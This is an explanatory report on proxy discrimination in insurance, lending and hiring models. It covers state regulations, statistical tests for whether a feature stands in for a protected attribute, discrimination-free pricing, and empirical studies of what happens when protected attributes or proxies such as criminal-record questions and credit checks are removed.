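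More than five years after the act, Colorado has still not adopted an official test for measuring discrimination. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* explains that the state reissued a bulletin on 10 June 2026 excusing insurers from describing their quantitative testing in annual reports until it adopts one. The rule in force, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), has applied to individual life insurance since 2023 and to private car insurance and health plans since 15 October 2025. It requires insurers to keep an inventory of their external data and models, have the board or a board committee oversee them, and maintain controls designed to find and fix unfair discrimination. The required controls concern only race, although the act protects several other attributes. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand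 AI-Related Governance* reports that a proposed version would have removed this limit.

Connecticut may be the next state to act. Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, that the state wants insurers to keep testing AI systems while they are in use.

### Rules that name proxies in general

New York and California regulate proxies without listing them. On 11 July 2024, New York's financial regulator adopted a circular letter on insurers' use of AI and external data in underwriting and pricing (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024, *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*). Lawyers disagree about what it requires. Workforce Bulletin's *Insurers in the Crosshairs, Part II* says the letter requires insurers to show that external data do not serve as a proxy for a protected class in a way that results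 in unfair or unlawful discrimination. According to Mayer Brown (2024), that requirement was in an earlier draft but the regulator dropped it, and insurers need only evaluate how far the data correlate with protected classes.

The difference matters for a feature like postcode. Nobody could show that postcode is uncorrelated with ethnicity in a segregated city, so an insurer that had to show postcode is not a proxy would need to show that using it causes no unlawful discrimination. An insurer that only had to evaluate the correlation could measure it and then justify using the feature. Either requirement keeps one advantage of a list, because the insurer has to do the work before a customer complains, but neither provides the clear answer that a list would.

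California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected one, according to Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025*. The definition does not require intent, but it doesn't specify how close the correlation must be. In the invented postcode V, 80% of people belong to group B. A court could easily call that correlation close, but it might hesitate if the share were 60%.

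California does not prohibit employers from using a feature just because it is a proxy. According to CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1*, an employer breaks the rule by using a selection criterion, including a proxy, "that discriminates" against applicants or employees. An employer may therefore keep a closely correlated feature if using it neither intentionally discriminates nor causes an unjustified disparate impact. The definition of a proxy is mainly useful for deciding which columns to check. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) adds that employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, so a rejected applicant's lawyer may be able to examine it.

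### Rebuilt features and real risks

The most obvious weakness of banning a feature is that a model may reconstruct it from other data. An Illinois employer that deletes postcodes may still have each applicant's school, telephone area code and distance from the workplace. In Michigan, insurers can reconstruct a banned feature without a model. Legislators also tend to ban data that have already caused a scandal. The EU's new ban on using social networks to assess consumer credit, for example, does not cover a lender's records of what its customers buy.

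The best answer is to combine the ban with a rule against discriminatory effects, as Illinois has done. An employer whose model infers postcodes from other data may comply with the postcode clause and still be liable if the results are discriminatory. The ban then serves as an easy first filter. It is a poor substitute for testing, and a firm that treats compliance with the ban as proof of fairness will be worse informed about its model than a firm with no list of banned features.

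A ban can also remove information about a real cause of risk. Car thefts and collisions depend partly on where people park and drive, so an insurer that ignores location will overcharge people in quiet areas. In the invented lender's table, residents of V default two percentage points more often than residents of U in the same group, so deleting postcode removes information about risk along with the proxy effect. The protected group does not always gain from the deletion. Without postcode or any other information, the lender would put everyone's risk of default at 8.5%, and at its actual limit of 10% it would approve everyone. If its limit were 8%, it would approve nobody, whereas with postcode it would approve everyone in U, including 100 members of B.

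Supporters of bans can accept this drawback and still think a ban is justified. Congress forbade health insurers to price by genetic information even though genes cause disease, because it did not want people to pay more because of their genes or avoid medical tests. This reasoning works well when people cannot change the feature and need the product. It is weaker when customers can act on what they know. In voluntary life insurance, people who know they are at high risk may buy more cover at a price that ignores the risk. That pushes up premiums and drives healthier customers away. The reasoning is also weaker for a feature such as mileage, where a higher price encourages people to drive less.

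### Permitting only approved grounds

Prince and Schwarcz suggest, as one of several possible responses to proxy discrimination, that a legislature could prohibit every ground of distinction it has not approved, as the Affordable Care Act does for health premiums. This would be stronger than banning features by name because it would leave a model very little from which to rebuild a forbidden attribute. A firm that wanted to use a new feature would also have to persuade a regulator first, so the regulator would not have to discover the feature inside a model already in use.

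A closed list can still contain proxies. California does not approve age as a factor for car insurance, but it requires insurers to use years of driving experience, which closely tracks age. Hawaii avoids this by banning both. The weight on an approved feature can also include a proxy effect, as the weight on postcode does for the invented lender. Unlike a list alone, California's ranking of factors can limit this effect.

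Closed lists also keep out new data that would help the people they are meant to protect. For instance, cheap rent records would let the invented lender approve three times as many members of group B without reducing its profit. If the list had been written before anyone thought of using rent records, the lender would have had to reject those additional applicants until a regulator approved the change. This problem is smallest for a standard product like a health plan, where a regulator can decide on a few factors for the whole market. It is larger in consumer lending, where applicants with short credit histories often depend on unusual evidence. In hiring, it may be serious enough to rule out closed lists, because jobs require such different skills that no regulator could list the relevant facts for every one.

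## How to tell whether a feature is a proxy

Most of the rules described so far depend partly on whether a feature stands in for a protected attribute, but definitions of a proxy differ. California's definition covers features "closely correlated" with the attribute, while Prince and Schwarcz's covers features that are useful because of that correlation. A feature can meet one definition and fail the other. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions in earlier work and concludes that the term covers several related concerns and has no single clear meaning.

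Two of the four main statistical tests, correlation and prediction, measure how well a feature reveals the protected attribute. The other two examine the feature's weight and its causal effect, and they come closer to measuring whether a model uses that information.

### Correlation with the group and prediction of it

The simplest test is the correlation between the feature X and group membership G:

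r = Cov(X, G) / (SD(X) × SD(G))

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. In the invented lender's table, with V and B coded as 1 and U and A as 0, the correlation between postcode and group is 0.6.

Correlation averages over everyone, so it can be low for a feature that reveals a great deal about a few people. If 10 of the 500 women in a pool of 1,000 job applicants are pregnant, the correlation between pregnancy and sex is only 0.1, even though every pregnant applicant is a woman. A firm that screened out features with correlations above 0.3 would keep pregnancy, the feature that EU courts treat most strictly.

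A second test asks how well the feature predicts the group. For each value x of the feature, it calculates

P(G = 1 | X = x)

This gives 100% for pregnancy. For postcode V it gives 80%, compared with 50% among all the lender's applicants. Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a version of this test for credit models in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. This version divides the feature's values into regions, finds the region where the group's share is highest, and compares that share with a threshold.

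A single threshold for all groups would be uneven. If a lender flagged features only when some region reached 95%, a group that makes up half the applicants would need odds of membership 19 times the usual ones. A group that makes up 3% would need odds about 614 times the usual ones, so the test would rarely protect it. Sharma instead fixes this multiple, called the Bayes factor K, and derives the threshold T from the group's overall share π:

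T = Kπ / (1 − π + Kπ)

With K at 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and about 37% for the smaller one. Postcode V has a Bayes factor of 4, and the lender decides whether that is too high. Sharma suggests comparing the postcode with features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which also differ between groups. Region size is also a choice, since small regions catch small pockets of a group but flag more features by chance.

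Neither test uses the outcome. Sharma considers this an advantage, because the result describes the feature itself and does not change with the prediction task. But it also means the tests cannot distinguish a feature that predicts default in its own right from one that predicts default only by revealing the group.

### The proxy effect as omitted variable bias

A third test checks whether a feature's weight changes when the modeller adds the protected attribute. Economists call the error from leaving out a relevant variable "omitted variable bias", and its formula gives the size of the proxy effect. Suppose the risk of default depends on postcode and group as follows:

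risk = a + bX + cG

Here b is the effect of living in V with group held fixed, and c is the difference between groups with postcode held fixed. An unaware model sees only X. Its weight on postcode is the difference in average risk between V and U, and the residents of V differ from those of U in two ways: they live in V, and more of them belong to B. Therefore

unaware weight = b + c × d, where d = P(G = 1 | V) − P(G = 1 | U)

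The product c × d is the proxy effect. It is zero if the feature does not track the group (d = 0) or if the group adds nothing to the prediction (c = 0). The formula still holds for a linear regression with more features, but d becomes the weight on X in a regression that predicts group from all the features.

In the table, a is 5%, b is 2 points and c is 5 points. Group B makes up 80% of V and 20% of U, so d is 0.6 and the proxy effect is 5 × 0.6 = 3 points. Adding the 2 points for b gives the unaware model's full gap of 5 points, from 6% in U to 11% in V.

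This test can give a very different result from the first two. Suppose we change the table so that the default rate is 6% in U and 11% in V for both groups. The correlation is still 0.6, V is still 80% B, and the unaware model still approves 80% of A and 20% of B. But the proxy effect is now zero, because group no longer helps to predict default among people with the same postcode. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives a similar example of an insurance model that is free of proxy discrimination by this standard but fails the three most common tests for equal treatment of groups.

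A feature can also be only weakly correlated with group and still be entirely a proxy. Suppose that whether an applicant gave a landline number has no effect of its own on default, and that group B makes up 55% of those who gave one and 45% of those who did not. The feature's correlation with group is only 0.1, so most screens would pass it. If it were the model's only feature and the groups' risks differed by 5 points, its weight would be half a point, all of it proxy effect. Sharma cites a Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if its predictive power comes entirely from its association with the group. The landline feature would meet that definition, but postcode would not, because two of its five points do not come from that association.

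### The discrimination-free price

The same calculation can produce a score without the proxy effect. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, distinguish three prices for a customer with permitted features x:

- **Best-estimate price:** m(x, g), the expected claims of people with features x in group g.
- **Unawareness price:** the sum over groups of m(x, g) × P(g | x).
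- **Discrimination-free price:** the sum over groups of m(x, g) × P(g).

The unawareness price weights each group by its share among people with the same features, which is how the model makes use of its implicit guess about membership. The discrimination-free price gives everyone the same weights, usually each group's share of all customers. For the invented lender, half of whose applicants belong to each group, the corrected risks are:

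U: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.5%

V: 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 12% = 9.5%

The gap is now the two points that postcode contributes within each group. Both figures are below the lender's 10% limit, so the lender would approve everyone, but 11% of the residents of V would still default. The correction makes the forecasts less accurate by design, and here it would cost the lender a quarter of its profit.

In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, a health insurer is allowed to use smoking but not sex. Women claim more often than men, and 85% of smokers are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers. A model that leaves out sex estimates the claim rate at 22.9% for smokers and 17.6% for non-smokers. After correcting for sex, the rates are 20.0% and 18.4%, so most of the apparent effect of smoking came from sex. If fewer women than men had smoked, the uncorrected model would have understated the risk of smoking,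 so a proxy effect can hide a real risk as well as exaggerate one.

In that example, the corrected prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 expected claims. The insurer can close the gap by setting the weight for women at 48.3% instead of their share of 44.8%. The invented lender's corrected risks still average 8.5%, the true rate, because the difference between groups is five points in both postcodes.

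Pope and Sydnor (2011) had already proposed essentially the same procedure in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. They estimate the weights with the protected attribute in the model, then score everyone as if they had the average value of that attribute. They argue that this removes proxy effects and predicts better than deleting contentious features such as postcodes and credit scores. Lindholm and colleagues extend the idea to any kind of model and deal with the shortfall in total premiums. Prince and Schwarcz list requiring such models as one possible response to proxy discrimination.

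Researchers still disagree about what the corrected price should be. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a premium that responds as little as possible to changes in the protected attribute. In its example, the premium for the riskiest customers rises above the best estimate for the riskier sex, which could not happen if the premium were an average of the best estimates for the two sexes. Lindholm and colleagues do not claim that their own definition matches any country's law. Their method also needs data on group membership, at least to train the model. Whether a firm may lawfully use the result is a separate question.

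The calculation cannot be done for features that only one group can have. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. No man has one, so there is no data on what a man with that degree would cost and nothing to average. The modeller must drop the feature or assume an answer. The test of changing weights therefore gives no result for the features that EU law treats most strictly, where an inextricable link is clearest.

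### Testing for a change in weight

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) audit features by fitting one regression without the protected attribute and one with it. They flag a feature if the change in its weight is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the original weight, a threshold they describe as their own judgement. In the invented lender's table, postcode's weight falls by 60%, which exceeds that threshold.

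They also found a mistake in the usual calculation of significance, which treats the two regressions as independent. Both regressions explain the same prices, so their errors largely move together, and the usual formula overstates the uncertainty about the change. They applied both formulas to the premiums that 34 insurers quoted for one standard driver in 923 Illinois postcodes. The change was significant for none of the insurers under the usual formula but for all 34 under the corrected one, and it exceeded 10% for 16 of them.

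The result shows how much an audit's conclusion can depend on a technical choice, but it is weaker evidence that the insurers' features work as proxies. The regressions explain prices rather than claims, which is also the flaw in Colorado's 2023 draft. The Illinois data give the racial make-up of postcodes, not the race of individual drivers, and insurers dispute the measure of risk. Huang and Hooker present the figures as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any company.

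### Following the causal path

The fourth test asks what would happen if someone changed the feature. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the invented lender it might be:

group → postcode → score

The first arrow represents segregation and the second represents the model. Under their definition, a score R involves no proxy discrimination through a feature P if, for any two values p and p′,

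P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means setting the feature to a value rather than selecting people who already have that value. If an auditor reruns the lender's model with U changed to V, the predicted risk rises from 6% to 11%, so the model fails. The corrected score also fails because it rises from 7.5% to 9.5%. This definition forbids any influence from a proxy, including influence that reflects real differences in risk.

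Someone has to decide whether postcode counts as a proxy, because the test cannot discover this. Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable affected by the attribute that "we choose to label as a proxy". The alternative is to label it a "resolving variable", which means accepting the attribute's influence on the decision through that variable. Their example is Berkeley's graduate admissions in the 1970s, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Anyone who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will see no discrimination in that difference. Similarly, the lender passes the test if postcode is labelled a resolving variable.

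Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that more data cannot always show whether group membership has an unacceptable influence on predictions. Even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, two causal diagrams can produce identical statistics for group, features, outcomes and predictions, with unacceptable influence in only one of them. An auditor therefore has to defend the diagram with evidence from outside the dataset, such as research on why people live where they do.

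The diagram can also show that deleting a proxy is not enough. Suppose that living in V makes commutes longer and that the lender's model uses commuting time. Postcode then still affects the score through commuting time, even after the postcode column is deleted. In a linear version of this problem, the model has to keep postcode to subtract its effect on commuting time.

### Proxies made from several features

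All four tests are easiest to apply to one column at a time, but a model can assemble a proxy from many. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a way to search for such combinations. A linear model adds up weighted features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ. They define a component C as any part of that sum that includes between none and all of each term, so it might contain the whole first term and half of the third. A component is a proxy if it scores high enough on two measures:

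association = Cov(C, G)² / (Var(C) × Var(G))

influence = Var(C) / Var(score)

Association is the squared correlation between a component and the protected group, and influence is the component's variation as a share of the variation in the final score. Both must meet their thresholds, so a feature that reveals the group but has negligible weight does not count as a proxy. The hypothetical lender's model has only one feature, postcode, with an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, so postcode would easily qualify as a proxy.

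One test of the method used a model that predicts violent crime rates in American communities from 90 features. The feature most closely associated with race had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 features reached 0.85. Another combination varied 14.5 times as much as the model's final score, but the remaining features cancelled out most of that variation, so someone who inspected only the final scores would not have seen it.

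The method lets the auditor exempt one feature whose use is justified and then checks whether a strong proxy remains without it. In an approximation of a Chicago police model, gang membership accounted for much of the association with race. In the crime model, exempting any one feature made little difference. Like the first two tests, this one does not measure how much of the component's predictive power comes from race. It would give the same result for the version of the postcode table in which group has no effect on default.

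Boosted trees are harder to screen because they use combinations of features that no sum of separate features can express. Suppose a lender's 1,000 applicants are split equally among city renters, city owners, rural renters and rural owners. Group B makes up 90% of the city renters and rural owners, and 10% of the other two categories. B then makes up half of all renters, half of all owners, half of city residents and half of rural residents. Neither feature alone has any correlation with group, but a tree that splits on both can identify the group with 90% accuracy.

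One remedy is to train a second model to predict group membership from all the features together. With hundreds of columns, this model will often succeed, but that shows only that the features contain information about group membership. For example, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a person's browsing history can reveal their gender.

Conversely, measures of a feature's importance can show that a model uses the feature, but not that it uses it as a proxy. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) examined credit default models that looked fair by conventional measures. It used SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its features, and found that marital status was consistently the most influential demographic proxy. But marital status may have influenced the predictions for reasons other than its link to sex, since married and single borrowers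 may repay differently within each sex.

For tree-based models, comparing whole predictions is more reliable than comparing weights. An auditor can subtract the discrimination-free estimate from the unaware one for each applicant. For the invented lender, the difference is −1.5 points in U and +1.5 points in V, a gap equal to the three-point proxy effect. The auditor doesn't have to decide which of several hundred features is responsible, but does need a good model of how risk varies with group.

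### Which legal test each statistic fits

| Statistical test | Result for postcode | Closest legal question | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group | 0.6 | Is the feature "closely correlated" with the attribute? | How close is too close |
| Prediction of group | 80% of V belongs to B | Is the feature inextricably linked to the attribute? | Whether the link is inherent or accidental |
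| Change in weight | Falls from 5 points to 2 | Is the feature useful because it stands in for the attribute? | How much substitution the law allows |
| Causal effect on the score | Risk rises from 6% to 11% | Does using the feature cause the disparity? | Which causes of a disparity are acceptable |

Intent depends on why people chose or kept the feature, and no calculation can show that. The change in the feature's weight when group membership is added to the model is still useful evidence. If the feature loses all its weight, the firm will find it harder to name a business reason for keeping it.

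**A test of effects** starts with the difference in approvals, 80% against 20%, which none of the four statistics measures. Rerunning the model with and without the feature helps to prove that the feature causes the difference. The proxy effect matters later, when the firm justifies the feature. A court that accepts predictive power as sufficient justification would count all five points in the lender's favour, while one that follows Kim's approach might count only two.

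The second test is the relevant one for an **inextricable link**, because the CJEU's cases concern features that only members of one group can have. But a share of 100% may not be enough, as Weerts and colleagues' example of people born in Laos suggests. A court cannot tell from statistics whether the overlap follows from the nature of the attribute, as with pregnancy, or happens to occur in one dataset.

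Applying a **named ban** requires no statistics if the banned feature is in the model. If a firm has deleted that feature, an inspector can check how well the remaining ones predict it (for example, how well they predict postcode, not race). Illinois's ban on postcodes "as a proxy" may still require one of the other tests, depending on how courts read it.

### What a regulator would have to specify

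A regulator that wanted firms to test for proxies would first have to choose one of these questions. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could set caps on "permissible proxy power" and develop them as courts learn more about particular variables. A cap on correlation would treat both versions of the postcode table alike, while a cap on the proxy effect would catch only the version in which group predicts default.

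If the regulator chose the proxy effect, it would need to name the outcome. The right outcome is actual defaults or claims, for the reason Colorado's draft illustrates. The regulator would also need to say which other features belong in the model. Suppose group B defaults more often only because its members have smaller savings. If the lender adds savings to the model, group no longer has any effect and postcode's weight falls to two points without any correction. Postcode is therefore a proxy in the first model but not the second. Some features that firms might add, such as past salary, may themselves reflect discrimination, so the regulator would have to decide which ones count as legitimate.

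The threshold could be a number of points or a share of the feature's weight. The landline column would fail a 10% limit on the share, because its whole weight is proxy effect, even though that weight is only half a point. It would pass a limit in points, but 20 such columns could together matter as much as postcode. Testing whole predictions avoids this problem, but the regulator would then have to choose the population used for the averages. A lender that refuses applicants with a risk above 9% would approve residents of V if group B made up 20% of that population (a corrected risk of 8%) and refuse them if it made up 50% (9.5%).

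Huang and Hooker recommend fixing all such choices before anyone looks at the data, so that a firm cannot pick the version it passes. They also argue that failing to find a significant difference is not evidence of fairness. For price differences between groups, their protocol allows three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. A firm passes only if the data show that the difference is within the permitted range. Otherwise, a small lender could pass because it had too few minority customers for the test to detect a difference.

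## What happens when attributes and proxies are removed

Supporters of a ban on an input usually expect it to protect the group concerned. Testing this means asking whether the gap between groups shrinks, whether predictions get worse, and who gains or loses. The invented lender approves anyone whose estimated default risk is below 10%, and its results depend on which inputs it may use:

| Inputs | A approved | B approved | Profit |
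|---|---|---|---|
| Group and postcode | 100% | 0% | $23,000 |
| Postcode only | 80% | 20% | $20,000 |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | $15,000 |

In this example, each deletion helps group B and costs the lender money. Deleting the group column also hurts some members of group A. The lender starts approving the 100 members of group B in postcode U, but it stops approving the 100 members of group A in postcode V, only 7% of whom would default.

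The effect would reverse if B were the safer group. A lender that knew who belonged to B would lower its estimate of their risk, and deleting the column would remove that advantage. In several credit datasets, for example, women default less often than men with similar finances.

### Removing sex and race from credit models

Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, studied car loans that a bank in an EU country made between 2003 and 2009. Women held slightly more than a quarter of the loans. About 1.3% of the women missed two monthly payments in a row, compared with 1.8% of the men. Andreeva and Matuszyk built a standard logistic regression with sex as an input, then removed that input. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the bank would have had little reason to prefer either version, but the model without sex accepted relatively fewer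 women.

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues ran a larger test on data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They trained models under three sets of rules. The American rules forbid lenders to collect or use gender. The rules modelled on Canada and the EU let lenders collect gender but not use it to score individuals, and Singapore's rules allow both.

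Ovchinnikov reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* that withholding gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25%. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* puts the sample at more than 300,000 borrowers. It reports that, in one simulation, using gender reduced women's rejection rate by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged.

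Ovchinnikov explains the result with an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five. Most past borrowers are men, so a model without gender data learns what three years of experience means for a man, and it rejects the woman. In the machine-learning models, the loss of other columns also contributed to the result. Developers create new columns from the raw data and keep those that improve predictions. Some columns are useful only in combination with gender, so they are dropped when gender is removed.

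The figure of 2.8 should be treated with some caution. It is based on comparing how often approved women and approved men repay, on the theory that a lender whose female customers repay more often has been stricter with women. Coots and colleagues point out that if more women than men are very safe borrowers, approved women will repay more often even when the lender judges everyone accurately and applies the same cut-off. A multiple is also hard to interpret without the size of the original gap. The fall in rejections is easier to interpret, although it comes from a simulation on one company's data and not from a change in the law.

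Coots and colleagues provide the best recent evidence, because they had all the features that an American online platform used to assess risk. They examined 79,251 personal loans from 2019 and estimated borrowers' race and gender from their names and addresses. If the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to each group should have earned about the same return. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform was charging women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

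The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained boosted trees on the same features, once without race and gender (the unaware model) and once with them (the aware model). They measured accuracy by how often a model assigns a higher risk to a borrower who defaults than to one who repays. The unaware model ranked 66.5% of such pairs correctly and the aware model 66.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. But the aware model's approval rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for women and 3 points lower for Black applicants. It also raised the average interest rate for Black borrowers by 0.8 points.

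On this platform, excluding race and gender helped Black applicants and hurt women. People who want equal prices for equal risk will object to both effects, but those who mainly want to widen Black borrowers' access to credit will welcome the first.

The audit is limited to one lender and uses estimated race, which is a noisy substitute for actual race. Returns on loans provide no information about people the platform wrongly refused. The platform's own model could also behave differently from the reconstruction, although the default rates suggest it does not. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

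A result from Mexico is consistent with the findings on gender. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) used delivery-app records to predict repayment. Training separate models for men and women made credit allocation fairer with little effect on accuracy.

### Removing the proxies as well

Andreeva and Matuszyk removed both sex and the variables associated with it. The model became significantly less accurate because those variables predicted default in their own right as well as acting as proxies for sex.

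In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) tested the same idea for race, using mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. She trained one model on everything except race and another that also left out the ten variables most correlated with race. Leaving out those variables narrowed the gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers but did not close it. Part of the narrowing occurred only because a model with fewer inputs gives everyone more similar predictions. A third model, restricted to a few traditional inputs such as income and debt-to-income ratio, was less accurate than the full one.

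Gillis also used the rest of the application data to predict whether a borrower was older than the local median, with an accuracy of 0.84, and whether the borrower was married, with an accuracy of 0.9. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Her comparison with postcodes is less reliable. She writes that application data identify Black borrowers better than postcode areas do, but she reports accuracies of 0.79 for the application data and 0.86 for the areas, which would mean the opposite.

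The larger weakness is that Gillis's data contain no actual defaults. She simulated them by modelling which applications lenders had rejected and scaling the results to match public default statistics. If those lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, her simulated defaults will include their bias. The simulation therefore shows well how features overlap, but is a poor guide to how much any real disparity would change. Using an earlier simulation on mortgage data, *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) found that restricting inputs can have little effect on disparities and can even widen price gaps.

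Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain when machine learning replaced traditional models. Most of that difference came from the new models' flexibility, so deleting proxies for race would probably leave much of it in place.

### When employers lose a signal

"Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Supporters often present them as a way to help Black men, who are more likely to have a record. To test this, Agan and Starr (*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, 2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect there in 2015. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a criminal record and whether his name was typical of Black or white men.

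When employers asked about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. After the same employers removed the question, the gap grew to 43% in the published version of the study. Princeton Alumni Weekly reported an earlier figure of 45%.

Suppose an employer believes that 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have a criminal record. If the application form includes a question about records, a Black man without one can say so, and the employer has no reason to guess. If the question is removed, an employer who wants to avoid people with records may treat him as having a 30% chance of one. A white man with a record benefits most from removing the question, because the employer's estimate for him falls from 100% to 10%. Using race in this way violates Title VII, but a rejected applicant would struggle to prove it.

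Agan and Starr suspect that employers also exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they call the policy "counterproductive" for reducing racial disparity in employment, at least when a government adopts it alone. But the experiment measured callbacks, not hires, and covered only young men applying for entry-level jobs in two places.

Studies of actual employment have produced conflicting results. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* reports that Jennifer Doleac found lower employment among Black and Hispanic men without college degrees after ban-the-box laws took effect, while Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in how Doleac and Benjamin Hansen had coded the laws.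 After the corrections, the fall in employment remained in one government survey but disappeared in a much larger one. The experiment is good evidence of how recruiters reacted at first, but the effect on employment is unsettled.

Eleven states had restricted employers' use of credit reports by the time of an early study. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that such bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points, although Black Americans' lower average credit scores might suggest that the bans would help them. The bans also raised the rate at which newly hired Black workers involuntarily lost their jobs by 4 percentage points, which suggests that employers were choosing less accurately.

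Their explanation depends on how precise each source of information is, and does not require employers to hold racial stereotypes. An employer who knows little about an applicant will assume that the applicant is close to average. Better information moves the estimate towards the truth. If an applicant is really 10 points better than average, the employer's typical estimate is

10 × P / (P + 1)

where P is the combined precision of the available signals, measured relative to how much the employer already knows about workers in general. Bartik and Nelson estimate that other screening tools, such as interviews, tell employers less about Black applicants. With invented figures, the effect on two equally good applicants looks like this:

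| | White applicant | Black applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of credit report | 1 | 1 |
| Precision of interview | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimate using both | 7.5 points | 6 points |
| Estimate using interview only | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |

If the employer hires anyone estimated to be at least 5 points above average, the ban keeps the Black applicant from getting the job and does not change the outcome for the white applicant. A weak Black applicant, 10 points below average, gets a higher estimate after the ban but still falls far short of the cutoff. The example ignores differences in average credit scores, which would offset some of the harm.

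Employers also looked for replacements when credit checks were banned. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) found that job advertisements asked for more education and experience after the bans. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but people with mid-to-low scores, people under 22 and Black workers did relatively worse. Education and experience can be proxies too, since groups differ in schooling and young people have had little time to gain experience.

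Bans on employers' credit checks did help some of the people they were designed for. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers' Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) found that the bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28% among unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. In an earlier version, Friedberg and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on minorities overall. This is compatible with Bartik and Nelson's result, because a ban helps applicants with bad credit reports and harms those whose good reports were the best evidence in their favour, and Black job-seekers include many of both.

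The same issue arises when governments delete old defaults from credit files. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* notes that several studies found that people whose defaults were deleted borrowed more. The effect on everyone else depends on how lenders respond once they can no longer tell these borrowers from people who never defaulted.

A credit or hiring model with no column for race or name cannot react quite as Agan and Starr's recruiters did, but it can still shift weight to the correlated features that remain. Bartik and Nelson's argument applies to it directly, because a model also relies on the average when its inputs contain little information about someone.

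### Unisex premiums and credit scores in insurance

According to Andreeva and Matuszyk, a 2015 study by McDonald found that men's and women's insurance premiums still differed after the *Test-Achats* ruling because insurers could use features correlated with gender, such as the customer's profession. Two predictions made before the ruling took effect had not accounted for such proxies: the insurance industry warned that women would pay more for car insurance, since they are safer drivers on average, and many people expected men and women to pay the same.

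Since the ruling, insurers must charge the same price to a man and a woman who have the same job, car and address and differ only in sex. But a woman in a mostly male occupation may pay more than before, and a man in a mostly female one may pay less, because their prices partly reflect how their colleagues drive. The ruling should have had more effect on annuities, because the facts annuity providers traditionally use, such as age and address, reveal little about a customer's sex.

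The FTC's 2007 study of American car insurance compared predictions of claims with and without credit scores. Including the scores raised average predicted risk by about 10% for Black drivers and about 4% for Hispanic drivers. When the FTC controlled for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income, the increase for Black drivers was still about 9%, so only around a tenth of the original increase came from the score acting as a proxy for those characteristics.

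Even so, removing the score would have lowered Black drivers' average predicted risk. Removing a feature can narrow a gap even when the feature is not mainly a proxy. Drivers with good scores, including those who were Black, would have paid more than their risk justified. The figures are almost 20 years old, and insurers now have far more data that might replace a credit score, including records of how customers drive.

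### Why the results differ

Whether the features already reveal group membership explains much of the variation. For a member of group B with features x, deleting the group column from an accurate model changes the estimated risk by

−c × P(A | x)

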